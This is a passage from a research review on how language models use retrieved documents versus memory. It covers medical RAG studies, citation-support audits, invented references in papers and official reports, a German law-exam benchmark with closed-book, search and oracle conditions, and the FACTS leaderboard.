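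**Selection.** The experts then matched the 1,627 references in the models' answers to the retrieved passages, making 26,032 judgements. GPT-4o cited 49% of the relevant passages it received, and Llama cited 28%. More than half of the retrieved passages that each model cited were irrelevant. The cited passages covered fewer must-have statements than the full retrieved set, a further drop of nearly 10% according to Kim and colleagues. This stage counted a passage as used if the answer cited it, so it did not test whether the citations were faithful.

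**Generation.** Finally, the experts judged whether the answers were true and complete. The table shows how the scores changed when the models had retrieved passages.

| Change with retrieval, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without any factual error | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Statements that were true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers covering every must-have statement | −2.5 | −2.5 |
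| Must-have statements covered | −0.4 | −5.4 |

The losses are mostly small. GPT-4o's six-point loss amounts to 12 of the 200 questions, and the experts agreed only moderately on what was true (0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The study is therefore stronger evidence that this common kind of RAG system failed to help than that it did harm.

It also roughly indicates how much of the answers came from memory. When none of the 16 passages supported a must-have statement, GPT-4o still included that statement 62% of the time, compared with 64% when it had no passages. Some of this content could have come from details in the question, but most of it probably came from memory. Kim and colleagues also conclude that the models had to rely mainly on their internal knowledge.

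Among GPT-4o's statements, 97.1% of those that cited a relevant passage were true, compared with 95.2% of those that cited an irrelevant one. The experts had defined relevance by the must-have statements, so an "irrelevant" passage could still have supported a minor point. Even so, the small gap suggests that GPT-4o often attached a poor citation to a correct statement drawn from memory. For Llama, the weaker model, the figures were 93.8% and 85.5%, so an irrelevant citation was a stronger sign of error.

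### How retrieval introduced errors, and two remedies

Retrieval sometimes made answers worse. Without it, GPT-4o correctly judged that a patient's level of the hormone prolactin, 28 ng/mL, was normal. With retrieval, it called the level abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 that did not apply to this patient. When asked for the safest single dose of the painkiller Advil, it answered 400 mg, probably because several retrieved studies had used that as the standard adult dose. Such passages can be accurate in their original context and still mislead, which is a different problem from retrieving a false document.

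Other errors began with a misunderstanding of the question. A search on whether poison ivy is contagious returned pages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama's answer described the character. Another patient asked how long this year's flu usually lasts. Both models correctly gave the length of the illness without retrieval, but gave the length of the flu season when given passages about past epidemics.

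Kim and colleagues tested two changes to the system. *Evidence filtering* removes irrelevant passages before the model sees them. Unmodified models were poor filters, so the team trained Llama on the experts' relevance judgements. *Query reformulation* has the model answer the question first, then uses that answer as the search query. On one exam set, reformulation raised the share of relevant passages from 13% to 32%, as judged by the trained filter.

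Together, the changes improved accuracy on the harder multiple-choice tests. Llama rose from 52.8% without retrieval to 64.8% on MedMCQA and from 13.6% to 21.8% on MedXpertQA, while GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points. GPT-4o did not improve on three other tests, where it already scored at least 86% without retrieval. The largest gains depended on choosing the best number of passages. Higher accuracy also does not necessarily mean that the answers are better supported. Query reformulation may even make it harder to tell where an answer came from, because the model's memory now influences which documents the search finds. A wrong first answer could bring back passages that agree with it.

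Another remedy is to restrict where the system searches. Masanneck and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, put 130 neurology questions to three versions of Perplexity, first with the open web and then with only the websites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. The share of correct answers rose from 60% to 78% for the basic version and from about 80% to nearly 90% for the other two. OpenEvidence, a service for health professionals that searches only medical literature, scored 82%. The questions came from the academy's guidelines, so the restriction limited the search to the sites most likely to hold the answers. A doctor with a question outside those guidelines would probably gain less.

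### Audits of newer models in 2026

The figures for invented links are the most out of date. In the 2024 preprint, 31% to 59% of the links produced by models without web access did not work. *Trust, truth and transparency* (Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy, 2026) found that by August 2025, five of the nine chatbots tested invented no references, although Grok 3 still invented 34% of its references.

Support for individual claims has improved less clearly. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen models on 222 questions written from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. The guidelines contained the answers, and every model received the same sections for a given question, so weak retrieval could not explain most of the differences between models. The models had to attach a word-for-word quotation to each clinical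 claim, and another model then judged whether the quotation alone supported the whole claim.

| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | At least partly supported by it | Fully supported by it | Fully supported after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 97.6% | 97.4% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
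| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

The larger models almost never invented a quotation or picked an unrelated one, but they often left part of the claim without evidence. If a claim named a drug, a dose and a group of patients, for example, a quotation that gave only the drug and dose would count as partial support. Longer claims were harder to cover, but length did not fully explain the missing evidence. Much of it was in the sections each model had read. When Zhang and colleagues searched those sections, they found quotations that raised Claude Opus 5's rate of full support from 37.1% to 85.1%.

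The last column is the fairest comparison with SourceCheckup, which also let the judge search a whole page for evidence. In that column, the leading models left about 7% to 15% of claims without full support, compared with 30% of statements for GPT-4o with web search in SourceCheckup. The 30% figure is therefore probably too high for a current model that has the right document. But the newer questions were also easier, since each had an answer in a guideline.

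The low relevance that Kim and colleagues measured may partly reflect their search method, a specialised medical retriever that compares vectors. In the audit, Zhang and colleagues got better results by having a language model read summaries of the guideline sections and choose among them than by comparing vectors or matching keywords. But their collection contained only four guidelines, and this method would be harder to apply to the millions of articles in PubMed.

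Support is much lower when the question has no settled answer. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested AI agents on unsolved biomedical research questions and checked 4,649 citations to real papers. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%, although a different judging model put that last share at 10.6%. DeepSeek-V4 supplied most of the citations, and 41.2% of its citations fully supported the claim, compared with 72.0% for DeepSeek-V4 Pro on the guideline questions. The share was lower even though a whole paper can contain more evidence than a short quotation. The two audits used different prompts and judges, but the type of question probably accounts for much of the gap.

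A model can also reach the right conclusion for reasons that its source does not support. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 the text of reports on 97 randomised trials and had them assess each trial's risk of bias. Reviewers routinely make this assessment when grading evidence, checking, for instance, whether a trial assigned its patients properly. When the team reduced the ratings to two categories, the models matched human reviewers in 90% to 98% of cases, but the trial reports supported only 60% to 65% of the models' individual claims.

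The true level of support may be higher. For each claim, the judge received only five short extracts, chosen by keyword search, and marked the claim as unsupported if the evidence was elsewhere in the report. Some claims may also have concerned information missing from the report, which no extract could confirm. These limits could help explain why GPT-5 reached only 64.3%, little better than the much older GPT-3.5. The judge was itself GPT-5, so in that case it was judging its own output.

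*Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* compares ChatGPT's answers to the same questions in 2024 and 2026 and also finds little progress. The share of fully accurate answers rose from 86.9% to 93.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. ChatGPT cited fewer sources in 2026, and a larger share of them were high quality, but the share that fully supported its claims did not rise significantly. Of the eight answers with clinically relevant errors in 2024, four were still misleading in 2026.

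None of these audits repeated Kim and colleagues' comparison of answers with and without retrieval. The small losses in that comparison were therefore measured only for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, and newer models may handle irrelevant passages better.

The citation format a model is asked to use can affect how many of its claims are supported. *Med-V1* (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions under seven different citation instructions. Both models produced the largest number of supported claims when asked for Vancouver-style references, which give authors, title and journal, and the smallest number when asked for only a PubMed number or a DOI, the codes that identify individual papers. GPT-5 also made more claims in the Vancouver style, which explains some of the difference in its results. But GPT-4o made similar numbers of claims in every style, so its result fits the idea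 that a model recalls a title more easily than an arbitrary string of digits.

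## Scientific references recalled from memory or found by search

A scientific paper's references credit earlier work, show when it appeared, and let readers check a claim against the research behind it. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe citations as a trust mechanism in which readers assume the cited work exists and supports the claim, and rarely check.

Researchers also copy references from one another's papers and from databases, so an error can spread beyond the paper that introduced it. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) traced a wrong identifier for a 2019 OpenAI report through hundreds of later citations. Such mistakes are older than language models. Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023) report in *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* that earlier audits of journals found errors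 in 4% to 48% of references.

### Garbled references and invented ones

A reference gives authors, a title, a journal, a year and often an identifier such as a DOI, all of which must belong to the same paper. When a model recalls a reference from memory, each detail can be plausible on its own, because the author works in the field, the journal covers the topic and the year fits, even if no paper matches them all. If a model got each of the five details right 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about 59% of its references would be fully correct.

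A garbled reference gets some details of a real paper wrong, while an invented reference cites a paper that does not exist. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) describes examples of both in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. One garbled reference, to a real paper on multistep reasoning, omits two of its authors, adds a researcher who did not write it, and gives the wrong conference and year. One invented reference attributes a nonexistent article about avatars to "John Smith and Jane Doe".

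A reader can usually correct a garbled reference by searching for the title. A wrong identifier is more confusing, because the link may open an unrelated paper. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which one model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. An invented reference gives the reader no paper to check, although the claim it accompanies may still be true.

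An invented reference usually indicates that the model was writing from memory, since it is unlikely to have come from a retrieved document. A correct reference is weaker evidence of where it came from, because a model can recall the details of a well-known paper without retrieving it.

### References from memory, 2023 to 2026

In April 2023, Bhattacharyya and colleagues had ChatGPT-3.5 write 30 short medical papers with references. Of the 115 references it produced, 47% were invented, 46% were real but inaccurate, and 7% were correct. The PubMed number was wrong in 93% and the year in 60%. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes another 2023 study, by Walters and Wilder, in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its citations and GPT-4 invented 18%.

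Topaz and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2026. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. Software searched for each title in four bibliographic indexes, and a person reviewed the possible matches. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the search could not find. For the five models first released in 2026, the share was 35.3%.

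| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Authors correct in those references | Every detail correct, out of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| All 26 models | 30.9% | 51.7% | 14.9% |

When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, it had the right journal 97.1% of the time and the right year 95.8% of the time, but the right authors only 51.7% of the time. Typically the first author was correct and the coauthors were invented. This is probably because other papers often shorten the author list to the first author's name and "et al.", so the training text repeats that name far more often than the rest. This would fit Smith and colleagues' finding that recall improves with frequency. Their formula also predicts better recall in larger models,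 and each developer's smallest model did produce the fewest references to real papers with working identifiers.

Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the requests on the grounds that it could not supply reliable details. It had the lowest rate of invented references, at 10.2% of all responses, but this was 21.3% of the requests it answered. Declining is more useful to a researcher than inventing a reference, but 24 of the 26 models declined fewer than 3% of requests.

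Fifty of the 69 passages in the test had been published with an invented reference, so some may have had no well-known paper to recall. The graders accepted any real paper, whether or not it supported the passage, so a reference marked fully correct could still have been useless as evidence.

### What a periodontology exam suggests about memory

*Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* (Dhaimade and Henderson, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 331 multiple-choice questions from an exam for trainee gum specialists. The models had to cite a source for each answer. When GPT-5 received the whole exam at once, a reviewer could fully verify about 62% of its citations to journal articles but only 36% of its citations to books.

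The gap between articles and textbooks could arise because the training text cites articles more consistently. An article appears in many reference lists in much the same form, often with a DOI. A textbook has several editions, and authors may cite the whole book, a chapter or a page. The gap could also come from the checking, because the single reviewer counted inaccessible sources as critically wrong, and books are often harder to access than articles.

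The format of the exam also seems to have affected how often GPT-5 hallucinated citations. Dhaimade and Henderson report that 51.5% of its citations were hallucinated when it was given all the questions together. They also report a figure of 32.0%, which is probably for GPT-5 given one question at a time, although the paper attributes it to GPT-4, which was not asked for citations. If so, the same weights produced both results, and the difference cannot be due to what the model had stored. GPT-5 would then have failed to recall information it had stored, as Calderon and colleagues found models do with Wikipedia facts.

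Web search is a possible alternative explanation. The researchers used the ordinary chat websites with default settings and did not report whether the models searched, which also makes Claude's much lower rate of 5.6% hard to interpret.

Answers with a valid citation were not significantly more likely to be correct. If the models had taken their answers from the sources they cited, correct answers should have come with valid citations more often than incorrect ones. The result is consistent with the models producing the answer and the reference separately, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a connection between valid citations and correct answers.

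### What web search changes

Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, compared chatbot versions with and without search. They asked three versions of ChatGPT and three of Gemini for papers on 25 topics in ear, nose and throat medicine, repeated each request on three consecutive days, and checked all 1,947 references. ChatGPT-4.1 with search was the most accurate, at 51%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with search at 41%. The four versions without search were less accurate. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the comparison is more informative now than the percentages.

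Some of the errors suggest that a model can garble a reference when copying it from retrieved text, even with the right page in its input, as well as when recalling it from memory. Incorrect author names often belonged to other works mentioned on the same page, as if the model had copied from the wrong line. Some DOIs were wrong only in the last digit and so identified a different paper.

Newer research agents run many searches and write long reports, so they have more chances to cite a bad source. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web links in answers from two such agents and eight simpler models with search. They counted a link as invented if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. Some real pages were never archived, so this method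 can count a dead link to a real page as invented.

By this measure, 10.7% of the agents' links were invented, compared with 4.8% for the simpler models. The agents' figure mostly reflects Google's Gemini agent, which supplied about three-quarters of their links and had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than most of the simpler models, so long reports don't necessarily have a higher share of invented links. Rao and colleagues suspect that some systems blend patterns from the pages they retrieve into new addresses, while OpenAI's agent may be restricted to linking to pages it visited.

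When models could use a simple tool to check their links and replace broken ones, the share that did not open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The much smaller GPT-5 nano used the tool but kept proposing flagged links. A link that opens may still not support the claim, as the medical audits showed.

### OpenScholar

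*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for writing literature reviews from retrieved papers. The team assembled a collection of 45 million open-access papers and split them into about 234 million passages. For each question, the system searches this collection, the academic search engine Semantic Scholar and the web, and passes the best results to the model that writes the answer.

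The writing model first drafts an answer with citations, then writes up to three comments on the draft. One comment might be that the answer covers only one type of experiment. If information is missing, the model also writes a new search query, and the system adds the retrieved passages to the input. The model revises the draft for each comment in turn. Finally, it checks that the passages support every claim that needs a citation, and adds any missing citations.

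The table shows results on two of the tests. In one, systems judged whether 208 biomedical claims were true. In the other, they answered 100 computer science questions that required several papers, and a model graded the answers mainly against points that experts had listed. The citation score runs from 0 to 100 and measures both whether statements have supporting citations and whether the citations given are relevant.

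| System | Biomedical claims judged correctly | Citation score | Computer science answers | Citation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 77.8% | 0.0 | 45.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o with retrieved passages | 79.3% | 47.9 | 52.4 | 31.1 |
| OpenScholar using GPT-4o | 81.3% | 56.5 | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| OpenScholar using its own small model | 76.0% | 43.6 | 51.1 | 47.9 |

Without retrieved passages, GPT-4o had to name papers from memory, and 78% to 90% of the papers it named did not exist. It therefore scored close to zero on citations. With retrieved passages, it had real papers to cite.

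On the biomedical claims, however, retrieval raised GPT-4o's accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, or about three claims. The model could evidently judge most of these claims without the papers. Many of its citations with retrieval may therefore be post-rationalised, which the citation score cannot detect. OpenScholar's final step could encourage this, because the model adds missing citations after writing the claims.

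Sixteen scientists also compared the systems' answers with 108 reviews written by experts. They preferred OpenScholar's answer 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o and 51% when it used the small model, but preferred GPT-4o alone less than a third of the time. The length of OpenScholar's answers probably helped. Its two versions averaged 1,447 and 706 words, compared with 424 for the experts, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*. The scientists valued the greater breadth and depth, so their preference does not by itself show that the citations were better.

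The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which built OpenScholar with the University of Washington, has since developed a successor, DR Tulu, that searches in several steps and writes longer reports (Ai2, *Now in Nature*, 2026).

### Nonexistent references in papers and official reports

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for invented references in 2.5 million papers containing 111 million references. Some references matched no record even before language models became common, because of obscure sources or formatting errors, so the researchers used that earlier rate as a baseline and attributed the later excess to AI. Extrapolating from data up to August, they estimate that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Their method checks only whether a title exists, so it misses references with a correct title but errors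 elsewhere.

Most papers with nonexistent references contain only a few among many real ones, which makes them easy to overlook. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 biology preprints through journal publication and found that 85.3% of the nonexistent references remained. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 76.7% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly. Checking is also slow. Sixteen people on Xu's team needed about a month to review 2,530 suspicious references.

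AI researchers' papers also contain false references. Sakai and colleagues examined papers from three language-processing conferences and found at least one nonexistent reference in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). The company GPTZero identified 100 false references in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Ansari classified 66 of these as entirely invented and 27 as mixtures of real and false details.

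The false references in these papers did not necessarily come from a language model. Sakai and colleagues found a nonexistent paper listed in Google Scholar, where an author could have copied it in good faith. Zhao and colleagues report that such entries are becoming more common. A model that searches could also find such an entry, and the invented reference in its answer would then come from retrieved evidence. Models working from memory seem to make up new references instead. When Topaz and colleagues gave models passages that had been published with an invented reference, the models almost never reproduced it.

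Official documents have had similar errors. The US government had to correct a 2025 report by the Make America Healthy Again Commission on children's health because the report appeared to cite references invented by AI. Ansari also mentions that the consulting firm Deloitte refunded 98,000 Australian dollars for work that contained fabricated citations.

### How conferences and journals have responded

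Many of the first responses were rules about the use of AI. Publishers such as IEEE require authors to disclose it, and guidelines for the AI conference ICLR 2026 warned against fabricated citations. Disclosure alone does not identify false references, so some organisers have begun to check for them. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, checked the final versions of its accepted papers and found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 of them.

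Preprint servers catch some nonexistent references indirectly. Moderators at arXiv, which hosts preprints in physics, mathematics and computing, do not systematically check references, but nonexistent references are 4.5 times as common in the papers they reject as in those they accept. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references still get through moderation.

Sakai and colleagues argue against penalising authors automatically, because a false reference may have come from a database and a correction is often enough. They recommend that authors run checking software before they submit. A person still has to review the warnings, because in their results only about 5% of papers with a single flagged reference contained one that did not exist, compared with about 77% of papers with four or more flagged references.

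Software can also prevent garbled references by copying the complete record from a database, so that the model does not have to write the author names or DOI. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) takes this approach, and Topaz and colleagues recommend it because models often invent coauthors. The model still has to choose the right paper. Zhao and colleagues think that citing a real paper for a claim it does not make is more common than citing an invented paper, and harder to detect.

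## German law examinations written with and without the statutes

A RAG system can write a poor answer because its search missed the right document, or because the model had the document and failed to use it. To tell these failures apart, researchers can skip the search and put the right documents directly into the model's input, which they call an *oracle* condition. This is only useful for testing, because someone has to know beforehand which documents matter.

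*GPBAM* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to German law exams and also measured how well each model has memorised the statutes. The closest earlier benchmark, *BenGER* (2026), contains 596 German exam cases but covers only closed-book answers, with retrieval switched off.

### The exam and its markers

GPBam has 81 practice cases in public law, which governs the state's dealings with citizens. They come from a University of Passau course that prepares students for the state examination. The model reads about 924 words of facts and writes a complete legal opinion, a *Gutachten*. For each issue, the opinion must pose the question, set out the legal requirements, apply them to the facts and reach a conclusion. The prompt describes the case as a four-hour exam for students.

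The facts of a case mention about four provisions (numbered sections or articles of a statute). The course's reference solution cites 52 on average, from about a dozen statutes, so the model has to work out which law applies. The cases are not public, and Al Zubaer and colleagues found no sign that any model had memorised the solutions. The longest run of words an essay shared with its own reference solution was typically seven words, compared with five for the solutions to other cases.

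GPT-oss-120b, Qwen3.6-35B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash mark the essays. Each compares the essay with the reference solution and gives a mark from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The essay's score is the median of the three marks, multiplied by 100, and the score of a model being tested is its average over the 81 cases. As a control, the team submitted each reference solution as an essay, and all scored 100. The solution to a different case and a copy of the facts both scored 0.

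These controls show only that the markers recognise a perfect answer and an irrelevant one. No lawyer has marked the essays. *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) compared models' marks with experts' marks on other German exams. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement reached 0.91 in public law but only 0.60 in criminal law. Those models had a marking scheme as well as a sample solution, whereas GPBam's markers have only the solution.

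Claude Opus 5 also re-marked 21 of the GPBam essays. It ranked them much as the three markers had (a correlation of 0.85) but marked the better essays more harshly, apparently because it penalised invented provisions and wrong conclusions more heavily. The ranking of the models is therefore more reliable than the gaps between their scores.

### Essays and statutes from memory

Without any documents, the 32 models scored between 4.81 (Llama 3.1 8B) and 76.42 (Claude Opus 5). Gemini 3.7 Flash came second with 67.10, followed by DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 43.77. The median was 30.2. Claude Opus 5 ran inside an agent program that added its own instructions, which may explain part of its lead.

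Most essays cited too little law. On average, 56% of the provisions an essay cited were also in the reference solution, but the essay cited only 16% of the provisions in that solution.

In a separate closed-book test, the models had to reproduce the text of 200 provisions from the name of the statute and the section number alone. Half were provisions that the reference solutions cite often, and half were those that German courts cite most. Suppose the model's text has m words, the official text has n, and the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed, has L. Then:

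recitation score = 100 × 2L / (m + n)

A perfect copy scores 100. On the provisions from the reference solutions, scores ranged from 7.42 for Llama 3.1 8B to 74.92 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. They closely followed the essay scores, with a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both tests. For the provisions courts cite most, the correlation was 0.81.

The weaker models may write poor opinions because they do not know the statutes. If so, giving them the statutes should raise their scores considerably.

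### Searching for the statutes

Al Zubaer and colleagues tried this with seven open-weight models. The two leading models were not among them, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems.

The collection held 113,362 provisions of federal and Bavarian law. A model first rewrote each case as three to five legal concepts or questions, and most versions of the system then searched for matching provisions by vector and by keyword. The team tested eight versions, which differed in how they found and ranked provisions and in how many they passed on. With ten passages, the model received between 3.5% and 9.6% of the provisions in the reference solution, and with fifty it received between 8.5% and 23.9%.

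The essays improved much less than the search did. The best version found nearly three times as many of the needed provisions as the worst, but the largest gain over closed-book writing was 4.1 points, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Three of the seven models did not improve significantly with any version. The team made 56 such comparisons without correcting for their number, so some of the significant gains may be due to chance.

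Even the best search missed three-quarters of the needed provisions, so this result alone does not show that the statutes are of little use. It does show how much the models relied on memory. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cited 26.4% of the needed provisions when the simplest search supplied only 3.5% of them, and 25.9% without a search. Some of these citations could have come from the case facts or from cross-references in the retrieved text, but most must have come from memory. The prompt encouraged this with a warning that the search results were incomplete and an instruction to cite any provision that applied, whether or not its text was there.

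Memorised knowledge also improved the search. In one version, a model predicted which provisions would be needed and the system looked them up by number. This found 9.0% of the needed provisions, compared with 3.5% for the simplest search, although it did slightly worse on state law.

### Supplying the right provisions

In the oracle condition, each model received the full text of the provisions cited in the reference solution, provided they were in the collection, as 91.3% were. All seven models improved, by 2.2 to 5.9 points, and the gain was significant for six.

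| Model | Closed-book score | Best score with search | Oracle score | Needed provisions cited, closed-book | Needed provisions cited, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.8 | 47.9 | 47.9 | 25.9% | 41.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.9 | 36.3 | 38.3 | 11.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6 | 32.7 | 32.8 | 14.6% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 30.6 | 33.1 | 35.3 | 17.1% | 36.6% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 29.8 | 32.4 | 35.6 | 15.0% | 35.6% |
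| Magistral Small | 23.3 | 22.8 | 25.9 | 11.4% | 19.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22.0 | 22.9 | 25.2 | 10.7% | 19.3% |

The "best score with search" column is generous to retrieval because it takes the best of eight versions after the fact.

The oracle gives models nearly all the provisions they need, so most of their remaining failures are in applying the law. Even with this help, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 28 points below Claude Opus 5, which was given no provisions. The weaker models also did not catch up with the stronger ones. No model cited half of the needed provisions, and citing more of them did not guarantee a better opinion. Qwen3-Next-80B nearly tripled the share it cited but gained only 2.2 points.

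The team then varied the oracle for three of the models. Giving them the names of the provisions without the text changed their scores by only −0.2 to +0.6 points, so the gain came from the wording of the statutes. This also makes it unlikely that the gain came from the instructions, which differed slightly from those in the closed-book test. A few central provisions accounted for most of the gain. When the models received the text of only the ten provisions cited most often, the gain fell from 5.4 to 5.3 points for Gemma, from 5.9 to 5.4 for GPT-oss and from 4.1 to 2.8 for DeepSeek.

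The oracle condition may understate how much the statutes could help. The instructions for essays with retrieval warned that some of the provisions were irrelevant. This warning made sense for search results, but in the oracle condition it may have led models to ignore provisions they needed. The collection also holds current versions of the statutes, some of which may have changed since the course solutions were written.

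Models also fail to use supplied text on much simpler questions. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examined 2,588 wrong answers from four models that had received a passage containing the correct answer. Depending on the model, 61% to 100% of these wrong answers had no meaningful overlap with the passage, which suggests the model had ignored it. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, so the finding may not apply to the much larger models in GPBam, whose oracle essays did use the statutes.

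### Why recitation and essay scores rise together

A generally more capable model would probably do better at both reciting statutes and writing essays, even if neither skill helped the other. Al Zubaer and colleagues therefore adjusted for the Artificial Analysis index, a measure of general ability available for 29 of the models. The index had a correlation of 0.85 with essay scores, and adjusting for it reduced the correlation between recitation and essay scores from 0.92 to 0.75.

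The remaining correlation could still partly reflect general ability, because the index measures ability imperfectly and 11 of its 29 values were estimates. The evidence from individual models is mixed. Mistral Large has an index of only 16, but it recites statutes better than any other open-weight model, and its essays scored higher than those of eleven models with an index of 20 or more. Llama 4 Maverick is about twice as good as GPT-5 mini at reciting the provisions that courts cite most, but its essays scored ten points lower. The researchers do not claim that knowing the statutes causes better essays.

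Recitation may also be a sign of wider legal knowledge. Judgments, commentaries and textbooks often quote the important provisions, so a model that can recite one has probably trained on many texts that explain how to apply it. This would explain why recitation predicts essay quality but providing the bare text of a statute, which lacks those explanations, adds little. GPBam does not test this, but researchers could by training otherwise identical models on different amounts of legal commentary and comparing their essays.

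### Whether statutes are the right evidence

German public law depends on concepts that courts and scholars have developed but statutes rarely name. One is the *Rücksichtnahmegebot*, a duty in building law to show consideration for neighbours. Such terms appear in 38.5% of the court decisions that Al Zubaer and colleagues examined but in only 0.39% of statute passages. A search of the statutes for such a term will usually find nothing, and a model given the right section still has to know how courts interpret it.

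The team tried one source based on case law, 38,966 headnotes, which are short summaries of points from court decisions. Giving the models the headnotes did not improve the essays significantly. But a headnote averages 40 words, so this is weak evidence about what a full judgment or a commentary would add. The headnotes were more useful for finding statutes. The search that found 23.9% of the needed law followed their references to provisions.

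Guidance on how to apply the law may help models more than full legal texts. Al Zubaer and colleagues cite a study by Wardas and Matthes of German employment contracts, in which full legal texts helped models only moderately and condensed examination guidelines helped more.

Some legal questions can be answered from statutes alone. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) describes a test on unemployment law across the 50 US states, in which a search system built around the structure of statutes reached 83% accuracy, ahead of two commercial legal research tools. The main task in such a survey is finding the right provision.

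### Memory, search and grounding on a general benchmark

Google DeepMind's FACTS suite measures memory and the use of documents with separate tests. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe the three that matter here, alongside another on images:

- **Parametric** asks 2,104 closed-book questions whose answers are in Wikipedia.
- **Search** asks questions that the model answers with a search tool.
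- **Grounding** supplies a document and checks whether a long answer is based on it.

| Model | Parametric | Search | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% |
| o3 | 57.1% | 74.8% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |

*AI Benchmark Digest* (The Aggregate Digest, 2026) reports that by March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest scores on memory (78.93%) and search (85.56%), and GPT-5.2 had the highest score on grounding (76.17%). Developers have released stronger models since then.

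Memory scores only weakly predicted grounding scores across the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues tested. OpenAI's o3, for example, recalled far more than Claude Opus 4.5 but kept much less closely to the documents it received. The rank correlation between the two scores works out at about 0.28, compared with 0.92 between recitation and essays in GPBam. Much of this difference probably comes from the tasks, because an answer can score well on grounding by keeping to the supplied document, whereas a legal opinion also needs knowledge that the statutes do not contain.

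Each FACTS test uses different questions, so subtracting a model's memory score from its search score does not measure the benefit of searching. GPBam can measure that benefit because each of the seven models writes on the same 81 cases with and without the statutes. The grounding score measures whether the evidence supports an answer, not whether the model took the answer from that evidence.

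## Models given false medical trials: does the document or the memory win?

When a document contradicts a model's memory, which is called a knowledge conflict, the model's answer can show which source it used, because each leads to a different answer. Researchers usually create these conflicts by asking a model a question without any documents, then asking it again with a passage that contradicts its first answer. In recent experiments, models mostly follow the passage when it is the only document in the input. But the results vary with how convincing the passage is, how strongly the model has memorised the fact and, most of all, what the model is prompted to do.

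### Swapped names and well-known facts

The early experiments seemed to contradict each other. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues changed only the answer in a passage, replacing it with another name, and their seven models still gave the memorised answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues later used fluent passages written to support a false answer, and models adopted that answer about 96% of the time.

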